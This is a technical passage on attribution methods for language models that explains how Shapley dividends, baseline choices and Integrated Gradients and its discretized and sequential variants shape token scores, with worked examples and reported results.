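Two 2026 studies use dividends to compare language models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 50 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions in templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. The features were the words of the question and the options, and the output was the log odds of the correct answer.

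One question asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. Between two templates, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" changed only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" changed from 0.52 to −0.06. Across all questions where two templates led to different answers, about half of the large interactions changed sign, and only 3 to 7 per cent kept their sign and roughly their size. Even where the answer stayed the same, most large interactions changed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two.

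To rank the models, Qin and colleagues divided each interaction's change by its average absolute size under the two templates. The result is 0 for no change and at most 2. The models' averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even 1.27 is high, since an interaction that keeps its sign must be about 4.5 times as large under one template as under the other to reach it. Interactions were generally more stable in larger models, in instruction-tuned models, and with prompts that included worked examples.

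Interactions among a small share of the words were the most stable, and those among a large share were the least stable. This may be partly because a dividend for $k$ words adds and subtracts $2^k$ outputs. If a new template changed each output independently by a typical amount $\sigma$, the dividend would typically change by $2^{k/2}\sigma$, which is $2\sigma$ for a pair and $32\sigma$ for ten words. Kang and colleagues preferred Fourier coefficients to dividends because the coefficients do not amplify noise in this way. The changes are unlikely to be fully independent in practice, so this calculation does not show how much of the instability is noise, but it does mean that we cannot attribute all of the instability to how the models handle complex phrases.

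In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared six methods of distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". They used older models from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families, the largest with 13 billion parameters. After distillation, the students had fewer large interactions and more that were close to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning did not have the same effect.

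A model with few interactions can still be far from additive. The exclusive-or game has only three non-zero dividends, no matter how many irrelevant words are added to the input, yet single-word terms explain none of its variance.

Wang and colleagues also compared each student's largest 10 per cent of interactions with the teacher's. Two unrelated lists would overlap by 10 per cent on average. For one student from each family, the overlap was 20 to 22 per cent before distillation. After distillation it rose in 17 of the 18 combinations of student and method, but never above 32 per cent. An explanation of a student's output is therefore a doubtful guide to what its teacher does with the same text. The overlap among important interactions could be higher. Qin and colleagues found that 3 to 5 per cent of interactions were enough to reproduce a model's outputs closely, so the top 10 per cent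 probably includes many that hardly matter.

Both studies replace words with a mask token, and a different token could change every output except the one for the full text, and therefore every dividend. Qin and colleagues keep the model and mask token the same when they switch templates, so a change of mask cannot explain the instability they found. Distillation changes the model and may change how it responds to masked text. Some of the students' additional sparsity could come from that change rather than from simpler processing of complete sentences.

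## What the baseline means and how it enters the scores

Because of completeness, attribution scores explain the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) compares the baseline to the stationary road against which people measure a car's speed. If an analyst changes the baseline, the scores explain a different difference in output, even though the text is the same.

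The earlier scores for "not good", −2 for "not" and 0.5 for "good", add up to −1.5, the difference between the phrase's logit and the logit of 0 when both words are missing. Suppose the analyst uses "very good" as the baseline instead, and the classifier gives that phrase a logit of 2.5. The scores must now add up to −4, the change from 2.5 to −1.5. "Good" appears in both phrases and scores 0, so "not" scores −4. Both sets of scores are correct, but the first measures the effect of adding both words, while the second measures the effect of replacing "very" with "not".

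### Tokens that match their baseline

A token whose baseline value equals its actual value always scores zero. Each IG score includes the factor $x_i-x'_i$, which is zero for such a token. In the Shapley formula, adding the token replaces its baseline value with the same value, so all its marginal contributions are zero.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar gets a score of 0, although such a reading would be fatal. In images, a black baseline likewise gives black pixels a score of 0, even when they make up the object the model recognised.

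An input can also contain a token used in the baseline. When BERT fills a gap marked by a mask token and the baseline consists of mask tokens, the input's mask token gets a score of zero, even though the model would have nothing to predict without it.

A token that is the same in the input and the baseline correctly gets a score of zero, because it cannot explain why the model's outputs for the two differ. The zero does not mean that the token had no influence on the output.

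These zeros are hard to avoid with another single baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues tried a baseline that gives each pixel the colour farthest from its own. No pixel matches its baseline, but the baseline carries much information about the image and so no longer represents missing information. A blurred copy of the image gives too little weight to pixels that resemble their neighbours, and random noise can match some pixels by chance.

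### How one token's baseline changes another token's score

In an additive model, a token's score depends on its own baseline value and on no other. If $f(x)=c+\sum_i g_i(x_i)$, both IG and the single-baseline Shapley value give

$$\phi_i=g_i(x_i)-g_i(x'_i).$$

When tokens interact, the baseline values of the other tokens also enter the score. The simplest case is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ with baseline $(a,b)$, where each token is a single number. If token 1 arrives first, the output goes from $ab$ to $x_1b$, a change of $(x_1-a)b$. If it arrives second, the output goes from $ax_2$ to $x_1x_2$, a change of $(x_1-a)x_2$. The Shapley value is the average of the two:

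$$\phi_1=\frac{(x_1-a)(x_2+b)}{2}.$$

IG gives the same result. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is the value of token 2, which moves steadily from $b$ to $x_2$ along the line, so its average is $(x_2+b)/2$. Multiplying by the distance $x_1-a$ gives the formula above. By symmetry, the score for token 2 is $(x_2-b)(x_1+a)/2$.

For the input $(2,1)$, whose output is 2, four baselines give these scores:

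| Baseline | Output on the baseline | Score of token 1 | Score of token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, −3) | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 3 |

In the top three rows, token 1's baseline is 0 and the total to be explained is 2. Token 1's score still falls from 1 to 0 and then to −2, only because token 2's baseline changes.

The baseline determines how much of the output counts as interaction, as well as how large the scores are. With baseline $(a,b)$, token 1 has a dividend of $(x_1-a)b$ on its own, and the pair has a dividend of $(x_1-a)(x_2-b)$. With baseline $(0,0)$, the whole output is an interaction. With baseline $(1,-1)$, token 1 gets a score of 0 because its own dividend of −1 cancels its half of the pair's dividend of 2, even though replacing token 1 with its baseline value would lower the output from 2 to 1.

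For any model with two tokens, changing token 2's baseline from $b$ to $b'$ changes the Shapley value of token 1 by

$$\tfrac12\Bigl[\bigl(f(x_1,b')-f(a,b')\bigr)-\bigl(f(x_1,b)-f(a,b)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

This is half the interaction between switching token 1 and switching token 2's baseline. It is zero for all possible values only if the model is additive, so any model with interactions has some inputs and baselines for which one token's score depends on the other token's baseline.

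For IG, the effect of a small change in token $j$'s baseline on token $i$'s score is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{IG}_i}{\partial x'_j}=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha,$$

where the second derivative measures how strongly token $j$ alters the effect of token $i$ at each point on the line. The factor $1-\alpha$ is largest at the baseline, so the interactions that matter most are those near the baseline, where the input looks least like the actual text. In a transformer, attention weights depend on all visible tokens, so these second derivatives are seldom zero.

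### Candidates for text

An image has at least an obvious blank version. Text has several rough equivalents:

| Baseline | What it stands for | Does the model meet it in training? | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | Nothing definite | No | Zero has no special meaning among embeddings |
| Padding token | Filler that evens out text lengths | Usually only where attention skips it | The model has not learned to read it as part of a text |
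| Unknown token | A word outside the vocabulary | Rarely, and many tokenizers have none | It indicates a strange word, not a missing one |
| Mask token | A word to be guessed | In BERT and masked diffusion models, but not in most text generators | The model can guess the word from its context |
| Mean embedding | A blend of the vocabulary | No | The output on an average is not the average output |
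| Deletion | The text without the word | Often, if the shorter text reads naturally | It moves the later tokens and rules out IG |
| Contrasting prompt | One specific alternative | Often, if the prompt reads naturally | All shared tokens score zero |
| Average over many baselines | A typical text | For each baseline, but not for mixtures with the input | The scores depend on the choice of texts |

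The zero embedding was the baseline originally proposed for IG on text, but where zero falls is an arbitrary result of how a network stores its embeddings. Suppose a linear model $f(x)=x$ receives $x=2$, and a copy of the model stores every input with 3 added, then subtracts the 3 before computing $f$. The two models always give the same output, but with a zero baseline the input scores 2 in the original and 5 in the copy. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, ran a similar test on image classifiers and argued that the comparison is unfair unless the baseline shifts with the inputs. Shifting it restores the score of 2 in this example, but the copy's baseline is then 3 rather than 0. Starting from zero can also make IG numerically inaccurate.

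*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes zero embeddings and padding tokens as states that autoregressive models were never trained to interpret as missing information. The effect of padding also depends on the attention mask. If the mask hides the padding token, the model behaves much as if the token had been removed; otherwise, the model processes an embedding that may have had little or no training.

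Deletion can leave ordinary text, as when "a really good film" becomes "a good film", but it can also leave broken text. The original and shortened inputs differ in length, so there is no straight line between them for IG to integrate along. Deletion therefore works only with Shapley values and other methods that run the model on altered texts.

Using a contrasting prompt as the baseline can avoid the problem of dividing interactions. For example, to explain why a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", an analyst could use "The capital of Italy is" as the baseline. If each country's name is a single token, only that token differs, and both methods give it the whole change in the logit of "Paris". Its score is exactly the effect of replacing "Italy" with "France". But "capital" scores zero because it is in both prompts, even though the model would probably not have answered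 "Paris" without it. To measure the effect of "capital", the analyst needs another baseline, such as "The currency of France is".

### The mask token as a trained absence

Mask tokens are arguably the best way to represent a missing word, at least in models trained with them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* bases its attribution method for Steerling-8B on this idea. Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, which generates text by filling in masked positions over several steps. Its training masks a random share of the tokens in each block of text, from none to all, so the model learns to work with heavily masked text. BERT's pretraining masks only about 12 per cent of tokens, so a baseline made entirely of masks is far from what BERT was trained on.

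Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B, runs IG from the mask embedding to the real one. Its definition of a faithful explanation requires accurate predictions and valid interventions. An intervention is valid if training covered the altered inputs. When an input is unlike any in training, the output may reflect how the model extrapolates rather than the effect of the removed token.

This is a good reason to prefer masks to zeros in such a model, but the developers overstate the case when they claim that the whole IG path consists of states from training. Only the two ends of the path occur in training. Between them, an embedding is a blend of a mask and a word, which the model never receives as input. A Shapley value function that masks whole tokens meets the requirement better than IG does.

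The paper also defines a token's attribution as the drop in the logit when a mask replaces that token. IG normally moves all tokens along the path together, so its scores equal these drops only when the tokens do not interact, and training the baseline does not solve this additivity problem.

The model learned in training that a mask stands for a hidden word, which the context may reveal, so masking a word is not the same as removing it. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of Paris, France", masking "Paris" removes little information, because the rest of the sentence implies it. A low score for "Paris" could then mean that the model can produce a similar output without the word, even if it relied on the word when it was present.

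### Averages over many baselines

The mean embedding is one compromise between possible baselines, but the model's output on it can differ from the average of the model's outputs on those baselines. For $f(x)=x^2$ with typical values of −1 and 1, the mean is 0. An input of 1 then scores $1-0=1$, even though both typical values give the same output as that input.

Expected Gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues that Sturmfels and colleagues examine, averages the scores instead. It draws baselines $x'$ from a distribution $D$, for example the training data, and computes

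$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Each sample uses one baseline from $D$ and one random point on the line between that baseline and the input, so a single average covers both the path and the distribution. The scores sum to $F(x)-\mathbb{E}[F(x')]$, so they account for the difference between the output and the average output over $D$. For $x^2$, the input of 1 now correctly scores 0.

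A token that matches some of the baselines no longer automatically scores zero, but the scores need more samples. Sturmfels and colleagues found that Expected Gradients was further from completeness than IG with the same number of samples.

The analyst still has to choose $D$, and when tokens interact, its average is not all that matters. Take $f=x_1x_2$ and the input $(2,1)$ again. If half the baselines are $(1,1)$ and half $(-1,-1)$, each token scores 0.5. If half are $(1,-1)$ and half $(-1,1)$, each token scores 1.5. In both cases, each token's baseline values average 0, and the single baseline $(0,0)$ would give scores of 1. In general,

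$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(x_1-\bar a)(x_2+\bar b)-\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)\bigr],$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average baseline values, and the covariance measures whether the two tend to be high or low together. In an additive model, the covariance would drop out. For text, this means that two collections of reference texts with the same word frequencies can give different scores if the words occur in different combinations.

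Sturmfels and colleagues compared several baselines by removing the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images. Baselines drawn from training images or uniform noise did better than most alternatives. The blurred baseline did as well as these only when the test removed pixels by blurring them. The researchers did not name a best baseline.

### Single-baseline, marginal and conditional Shapley values

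For Shapley values, the same choice sits inside the value function $v(S)$. The single-baseline version used so far inserts fixed values for the tokens outside $S$. The two main alternatives average over values from the data:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{N\setminus S})\bigr],$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

The marginal (interventional) version draws the missing tokens from the data regardless of which tokens remain. Because of the additivity axiom, its Shapley values are the single-baseline scores averaged over those draws, much as Expected Gradients averages IG. The conditional (observational) version draws the missing tokens only from texts that contain the remaining ones.

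Suppose that "San" and "Francisco" always occur together in the data, and that half of the texts contain them. A classifier outputs 1 if "Francisco" is present and 0 otherwise. For a text with both words, the marginal version gives "Francisco" a score of 1/2 and "San" a score of 0. In the conditional version, each word implies the other, so $v$ rises from 1/2 to 1 when either word is included. Each word therefore scores 1/4, although the classifier never uses "San".

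The marginal scores describe the classifier better, but computing them requires running it on texts that contain "San" without "Francisco", which never occur in the data. The conditional version avoids such texts, but for language it requires a second model to fill in missing words plausibly, so its scores depend on both models.

The two versions can differ even when the model is linear. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the earlier formula for linear models, a coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, gives the marginal score. The conditional score can also depend on the other features through their correlations, as the score for "San" did. So the rule that only a token's own baseline matters in an additive model holds for single-baseline and marginal scores, but not for conditional ones.

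Sundararajan and Najmi list further versions. One retrains the model on every subset of the features, which measures how useful a feature is for learning the task rather than how one trained model uses it. Another draws each missing feature independently of all other features, including the other missing ones. This removes the covariance term from the scores for $x_1x_2$, but in text it fills the gaps with unrelated words.

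### Criteria for choosing a baseline

IG's inventors recommended a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores sum roughly to the output. Cui and Fan object that a baseline should depend on the input alone. They give the example of an object detector, which returns box coordinates as well as class scores. It still returns boxes for a black image, and finding an image that brings every coordinate to zero is almost impossible. They suggest that the criterion seemed workable because a softmax over many classes easily produces probabilities near zero.

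The same is true of text generators. Almost any text that is not about France gives "Paris" a probability near zero, so the criterion excludes few baselines. In a sentiment classifier with two classes, a near-zero probability of "positive" is a confident prediction of "negative". Logits have no natural zero, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A baseline output near zero makes the sum of the scores easier to interpret, but an analyst can use any other baseline and report its output.

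The inventors also wanted the baseline to carry no signal. Tan notes that a baseline can be uninformative for people, for the dataset or for the model, and that most proposals are uninformative only for people. A black image looks empty to a person, but it is highly informative to a classifier that separates black images from white ones. An empty message could likewise be informative to a spam filter. Using an uninformative baseline is a reasonable aim, but we can check whether a baseline meets it only if we specify for whom or what it should be uninformative.

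Tan requires the baseline to give a neutral prediction. He uses the input on which the model is least certain, meaning that its class probabilities have the highest entropy. In small artificial datasets where he knew which features mattered, IG was most accurate with baselines near that input. On handwritten digits, where the correct attributions are unknown, he compared IG with a combination of other explanation methods. For two networks that were least certain far from zero, the baselines that gave the best agreement were also away from zero. This is evidence against using zero by default, but agreement with other explanation methods is a weak test of whether an explanation is right.

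When tokens interact, baselines that all give a neutral prediction can also produce different scores. If $x_1x_2$ is the log odds of a classifier, the baselines $(0,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(0,-3)$ all give a probability of one half, but token 1 scores 1, 0 and −2 respectively, as the earlier table shows. A prediction can also be neutral because strong cues cancel, as "superb" and "terrible" might in a review. For a text generator, the most uncertain prediction would give every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which is very different from its prediction after any ordinary text.

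Validity, the requirement that the model has seen the altered inputs in training, is easier to defend because it concerns whether the model's outputs can be trusted. It rules out zero embeddings in most models and mask tokens in models that never trained on them. But it does not determine a single baseline, because every ordinary sentence meets it. "Very good" and "quite good" are both valid baselines for "not good", and the score for "not" will generally differ between them.

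Cui and Fan conclude that any input can serve as the baseline, as long as the analyst explains the scores as a comparison with it. This follows from completeness. They prefer a black image because they think people and models both interpret pixel values upwards from zero. Embeddings have no such scale, so this preference is less useful here. They also propose judging an explanation by how closely its scores satisfy completeness, but this test cannot help choose a baseline, because exact IG scores satisfy completeness for every baseline.

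### Stating the question for text generators

When a model generates text, the analyst has more to specify. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that scores for such models have no fixed meaning until the analyst states five things: the quantity to explain (such as a logit or a probability), what stays fixed, which output is the target, how the model generates text, and which features may receive a score. Nguyen calls this list a contract and argues that researchers should evaluate a method together with it.

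His example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When it writes "noir", its input includes the prompt and the words it has already written, "Le chien est". If these words can receive scores, they get much of the attribution, because they help to predict what kind of word comes next. If they stay fixed, most of the attribution goes to "black". This choice matters when a summary contains a false statement, because high scores for the summary's own earlier words do not show that the source document had no influence. Someone who reads them that way may try to fix the wrong thing.

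Nguyen measured how IG scores were divided among parts of the input to OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. For 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier words accounted for 29 per cent of the total size of the scores, the question for 25 per cent and the system prompt for 10 per cent. Formatting tokens, especially the start token, accounted for the remaining 36 per cent.

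Nguyen held the earlier words fixed by using their actual embeddings as their baseline, which made their scores exactly zero. The prompt tokens kept their zero baseline, so in an additive model the prompt tokens' scores would not have changed. But the rank correlation between their old and new scores was only 0.63, and on average little more than half of the top five tokens stayed the same. This is the effect seen in $x_1x_2$, where changing one token's baseline changed the other's score.

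Part of the change may be numerical error. On 60 of the questions, the sum of IG's scores with 200 steps differed from the correct total by a median of 47 per cent. Keeping the choice of sub-networks fixed along the path reduced the median error to 17 per cent.

How much tokens interact also depends on which model output is being explained. The classifier for "superb acting" was additive in its logit, and "superb" raised the logit by 2.0 in either order. If that logit is the log odds of "positive", "superb" raises the probability of "positive" by 0.35 when it is added first and by 0.30 when it is added second. The tokens therefore interact when the probability is explained, and each token's score depends on the other's baseline.

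Nguyen found that IG scores for a token's probability and for its log-probability had a rank correlation of only 0.47. At any single point, the two gradients differ by the same factor for every input token, so they rank those tokens identically. The rankings diverge because IG averages the gradients over a path. Using the probability gives more weight to points where the target token is already likely, and which points those are depends on the baseline.

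The contract therefore needs a sixth item that specifies the baseline. Nguyen's list includes which tokens stay fixed but not what replaces the others, and his experiments use zero embeddings throughout. Two analysts could agree on all five of his items and still get different scores if one used zeros and the other used mask tokens.

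## What Integrated Gradients meets between the baseline and the input

For text, almost every point on IG's straight path from the baseline to the input is a blend of embeddings that matches no token's embedding, so the model was never trained on it.

The model's behaviour on these blends still affects the scores. As shown earlier, IG divides credit between the features differently for $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$, only because the two functions differ at points where the features are partly present. Two language models that give the same output as each other on every real text could also differ on blends, and their IG scores would then differ.

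### Layer normalisation near a zero baseline

Layer normalisation makes this problem severe when the baseline is zero. Before its learned scaling and shift, it turns entry $x_i$ of a vector into

$$\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the vector by $\alpha$ also multiplies $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by $\alpha$, so the result hardly changes until $\alpha\sigma$ gets close to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. On a path from zero, the embedding at each point is exactly $\alpha$ times the real one. The normalised vector therefore does almost all of its changing next to the baseline and then stays nearly still.

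Suppose that $\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.00001$. Each normalised entry is then $x_i-\mu$ multiplied by

$$g(\alpha)=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\varepsilon}}.$$

This function rises from 0 to about 1, and it has already reached 0.988 at $\alpha=0.02$. If IG uses 50 equal steps and evaluates each at its right end, it takes its first gradient at $\alpha=0.02$. The gradient is 316 at the baseline, 1.2 at $\alpha=0.02$ and 0.15 at $\alpha=0.04$. The 50 gradients, each multiplied by the step size of 0.02, add up to 0.029, so IG recovers about 3 per cent of the true change.

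Adding steps improves the estimate slowly. With 100 steps it recovers 11 per cent of the true change, with 300 it recovers 49 per cent, and with 1,000 it recovers 84 per cent. Coming within 5 per cent takes about 3,200 steps. Evaluating the gradient at the left end of each step overshoots, because the sum then includes the gradient of 316 and comes to 6.35, more than six times the true change.

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove a general version of this result as their Proposition 5. For layer normalisation with a zero baseline and any fixed number of steps, the IG sum tends to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. The proof looks at how a normalised entry changes when the whole vector grows in proportion. That rate is

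$$\frac{(x_i-\mu)\,\varepsilon}{(\sigma^2+\varepsilon)^{3/2}},$$

which vanishes with $\varepsilon$. Every point that IG samples lies on the line through zero and the input, so every term in the sum vanishes too.

Mehri and colleagues call the resulting instability theoretically unavoidable for a fixed number of steps. The exact integral still gives the full change for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, but the number of steps needed to approximate it grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$.

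Layer normalisation also weakens an argument for the zero baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, and that a zero embedding therefore represents a complete lack of importance. But if the model normalises each embedding directly, the embedding's length has almost no effect on the output.

### When the problem is milder

The example assumes that only the scaled embedding enters the normalisation. Many models add a position embedding first, which an analyst can hold fixed along the path. Suppose the word's embedding has length 1 and the position embedding has length 0.5 at a right angle to it. The word's share of the normalised vector is then $\alpha/\sqrt{\alpha^2+0.25}$, which rises gradually, and a 50-step approximation comes within about 2 per cent of the correct change.

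Residual connections have a similar effect in later layers. They add each layer's output to its input, and the parts of this sum do not all shrink in proportion, so the sum's direction can keep changing along the whole path as it enters the next normalisation.

If the embedding's entries have a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 1, the same 50 steps recover 84 per cent of the change, because the embedding stays comparable to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ over more of the path.

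With a non-zero baseline, such as a mask token or another word, the path normally changes the embedding's direction as well as its length. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that versions of IG agree strongly on MIB, a benchmark for locating the parts of a language model responsible for its behaviour, and suggests that activations change by similar amounts at each step. The change in direction may help explain this result, since MIB pairs prompts with contrasting ones and its paths therefore need not start from zero.

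An analyst who wants to keep a zero baseline can put more steps near it. In the example with $\sigma=1$, placing the 50 points at $\alpha=(k/50)^2$ and weighting each gradient by the length of its step recovers 71 per cent of the change instead of 3 per cent.

### What the completeness check can and cannot detect

Comparing the sum of the scores with the total that completeness requires reveals these errors. In the example, the scores add up to 0.03 instead of 1. Nguyen's check of 200-step IG with a zero baseline also found large errors. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) uses only eight steps on a model that reads both text and images, but its baseline consists of padding tokens and a black image, so the zero-baseline calculation does not carry over directly.

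Passing the check does not make the scores right. It tests only their sum, and an excess for one token can cancel a shortfall for another. Even exact scores can depend on something that has no noticeable effect on the model's output. Consider a simplified normalisation,

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\frac{x_1}{\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2+\varepsilon}},$$

with a zero baseline and the input $(3,4)$. The output is 0.6 for any small $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the exact IG scores are 3.31 and −2.71. When $\varepsilon=10^{-12}$, they are 6.41 and −5.81. Both pairs satisfy completeness, yet a constant that exists only to prevent division by zero has roughly doubled them. If both numbers belong to one token's embedding, adding them gives that token 0.6 either way. The problem therefore mainly concerns scores for individual numbers inside a vector.

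Reducing the completeness error also did little to improve IG's scores in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021). The experiment used DistilBERT on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, with padding as the baseline. Going from 10 to 300 steps cut the average error from 8.1 to 0.7 per cent. Sanyal and Ren tested the scores by replacing the top 20 per cent of words with padding and measuring the change in the log-probability of the predicted class, which they call log-odds. More negative values are better, and log-odds went from −0.98 to −0.94. A large completeness error is a reason to reject a set of scores, but below a few per cent it seems to matter little.

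### Results on vision transformers and text generators

Mehri and colleagues tested 50-step IG on vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. Their deletion test removes the highest-scoring patches first and subtracts the area under the accuracy curve from 100, so higher is better. The second column of the table shows averages over four image datasets for the ViT-B model, and the third shows averages over seven other models on ImageNet.

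| Method | ViT-B | Seven other models |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 26.9 | 25.4 |
| Input times gradient | 37.0 | 30.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 36.6 | 32.1 |
| Input times gradient with LibraGrad | 38.1 | 45.1 |
| FullGrad+ | 48.1 | 40.6 |
| FullGrad+ with LibraGrad | 62.8 | 64.2 |

With a zero baseline, input times gradient is the same as IG with one step. The other 49 steps therefore gave no improvement on ViT-B and little on the other models. IG's completeness error averaged 6.2 logits over the seven models, compared with 8.3 for input times gradient. IG's error ranged from 4.0 to 8.5 logits. On CLIP-H it was 8.2, compared with only 1.3 for input times gradient.

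LibraGrad changes how gradients pass back through a model without changing its output. It treats the divisor in layer normalisation, the attention weights and the gates in activation functions as constants. Because it holds the attention weights constant, the scores leave out any effect a token has by redirecting attention. FullGrad+ collects credit from every layer and from the model's bias terms, which are constants that the network adds to its calculations. FullGrad is a version that uses only the input and the bias terms. With LibraGrad's changes, it had a completeness error of 0.0 on every model, which follows from its construction.

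An experiment on one of the models, EVA2-S, suggests that layer normalisation is the main cause of the problems with gradients. FullGrad+ with all the corrections scored 71.7 on the deletion test. Without the correction for layer normalisation it scored 49.9, close to the uncorrected method's 48.0, while without the correction for attention it still scored 65.2. But it scored 61.2 without both, so the effects of the corrections are not additive.

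This evidence concerns FullGrad+, and Proposition 5 concerns a single normalisation, so neither shows how much of IG's error in a complete vision transformer comes from layer normalisation. IG's results also depend on which labels the test uses. On ViT-L, IG scored 35.9 and input times gradient scored 33.9 with the model's predicted labels, compared with 46.3 and 40.1 with the true labels. With the true labels, IG also scored slightly higher than input times gradient with LibraGrad, which scored 45.9.

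The pattern on text generators is similar. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compared 20-point IG with input times gradient on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 4 billion parameters each. It replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. With two datasets per model, input times gradient was clearly better in six of the twelve comparisons, IG was clearly better in one, and the other five were nearly equal. The largest gap was on one dataset with Gemma-3 1B, where IG scored −0.69 and input times gradient scored −1.56. Extra points along the path can therefore make the ranking worse.

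### Discretized IG

Sanyal and Ren blame the blends. They propose Discretized IG (DIG), which replaces the straight line with a path whose points lie close to real words. The algorithm works backwards from each word to a padding token:

1. It finds the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space, 500 in the main version.
2. It picks one as an anchor. The "greedy" version picks the neighbour that needs the least adjustment in the next step, and "MaxCount" picks the one with the most coordinates already between the word and the baseline.
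3. It adjusts any coordinate that falls outside that range, so that no coordinate doubles back along the path. The adjusted embedding becomes the next point.
4. It repeats the search from the anchor until it has the required number of points.

DIG then multiplies each gradient by the distance to the next point and adds up the results. It still satisfies completeness and the additivity axiom, gives a feature with no effect a score of zero, and gives two models with identical outputs identical scores. It does not guarantee symmetry, because the straight line is the only single path that does.

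Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on DistilBERT, RoBERTa and BERT, each trained on three collections of film reviews. The better version of DIG had better log-odds than IG in every setting except RoBERTa on IMDB. On SST2, for example, DistilBERT's log-odds improved from −0.95 to −1.26. In a separate study with 50 sentences from each of two datasets, people also ranked DIG's explanations above IG's, although an explanation can look convincing without describing the model correctly.

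For DistilBERT on SST2, the average distance from the path points to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.227. But this may not be why the scores improved. When Sanyal and Ren picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, log-odds on IMDB were −0.83, compared with −0.45 for IG and −0.88 for the best version of DIG, so searching for nearby words accounted for only about a tenth of the gain.

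Adding points doesn't make DIG more accurate, because it lengthens the path instead of approximating the same path more finely. Its completeness error rose from 2.3 per cent with 10 points to 11.0 per cent with 300. Inserting midpoints between existing points does reduce the error. Three rounds cut it from 4.9 to 1.9 per cent, while log-odds got slightly worse, from −1.26 to −1.18.

### Sequential IG

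DIG still moves all the words at once. Each interpolated embedding may be close to a real word's, but together they can form a sentence with a different meaning or none. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) therefore moves one word at a time. For each word, Sequential IG (SIG) follows a straight line from the mask token's embedding to that word's embedding, while keeping every other word at its real embedding. It then divides all the scores by a common factor.

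Completeness now holds for each word separately. Before the division, the score of word $i$ is

$$\mathrm{SIG}_i=F(x)-F(\bar x^{\,i}),$$

where $\bar x^{\,i}$ is the text with only word $i$ masked. The scores no longer have to sum to the difference between the full text and a fully masked one. In "not good", with the earlier logits standing in for masked outputs, "good" would score −1 and "not" −3.5. These are the exact effects of removing each word, but they sum to −4.5, while the total change is −1.5. SIG counts the pair's dividend of −3 once for each word.

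The formula also means that masking each word in turn and running the model once per word gives exactly the same word scores as SIG, without gradients. The blends have no effect on these scores. The integral is useful only for dividing a word's score among the numbers in its embedding.

Enguehard says that SIG loses symmetry in general and gives the example of two identical words in a model that treats its two inputs alike. In that example, however, the words get equal scores, because masking either one produces the same output. Symmetry can fail for individual numbers in different embeddings. In the product $abc$, suppose $a$ and $c$ belong to one word and $b$ to another, and each has baseline 0 and input value 1. SIG gives $a$ a score of 1/2 and $b$ a score of 1, although swapping them leaves the product unchanged.

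Enguehard repeated Sanyal and Ren's experiments with both padding and mask baselines. These are the log-odds on SST2:

| Baseline | Method | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | IG | −0.95 | −0.73 | −0.66 |
| Padding | DIG | −1.22 | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| Padding | SIG | −1.99 | −1.35 | −1.30 |
| Mask | IG | −1.96 | −1.44 | −0.98 |
| Mask | DIG | −1.69 | −0.82 | −0.78 |
| Mask | SIG | −2.02 | −1.62 | −1.19 |

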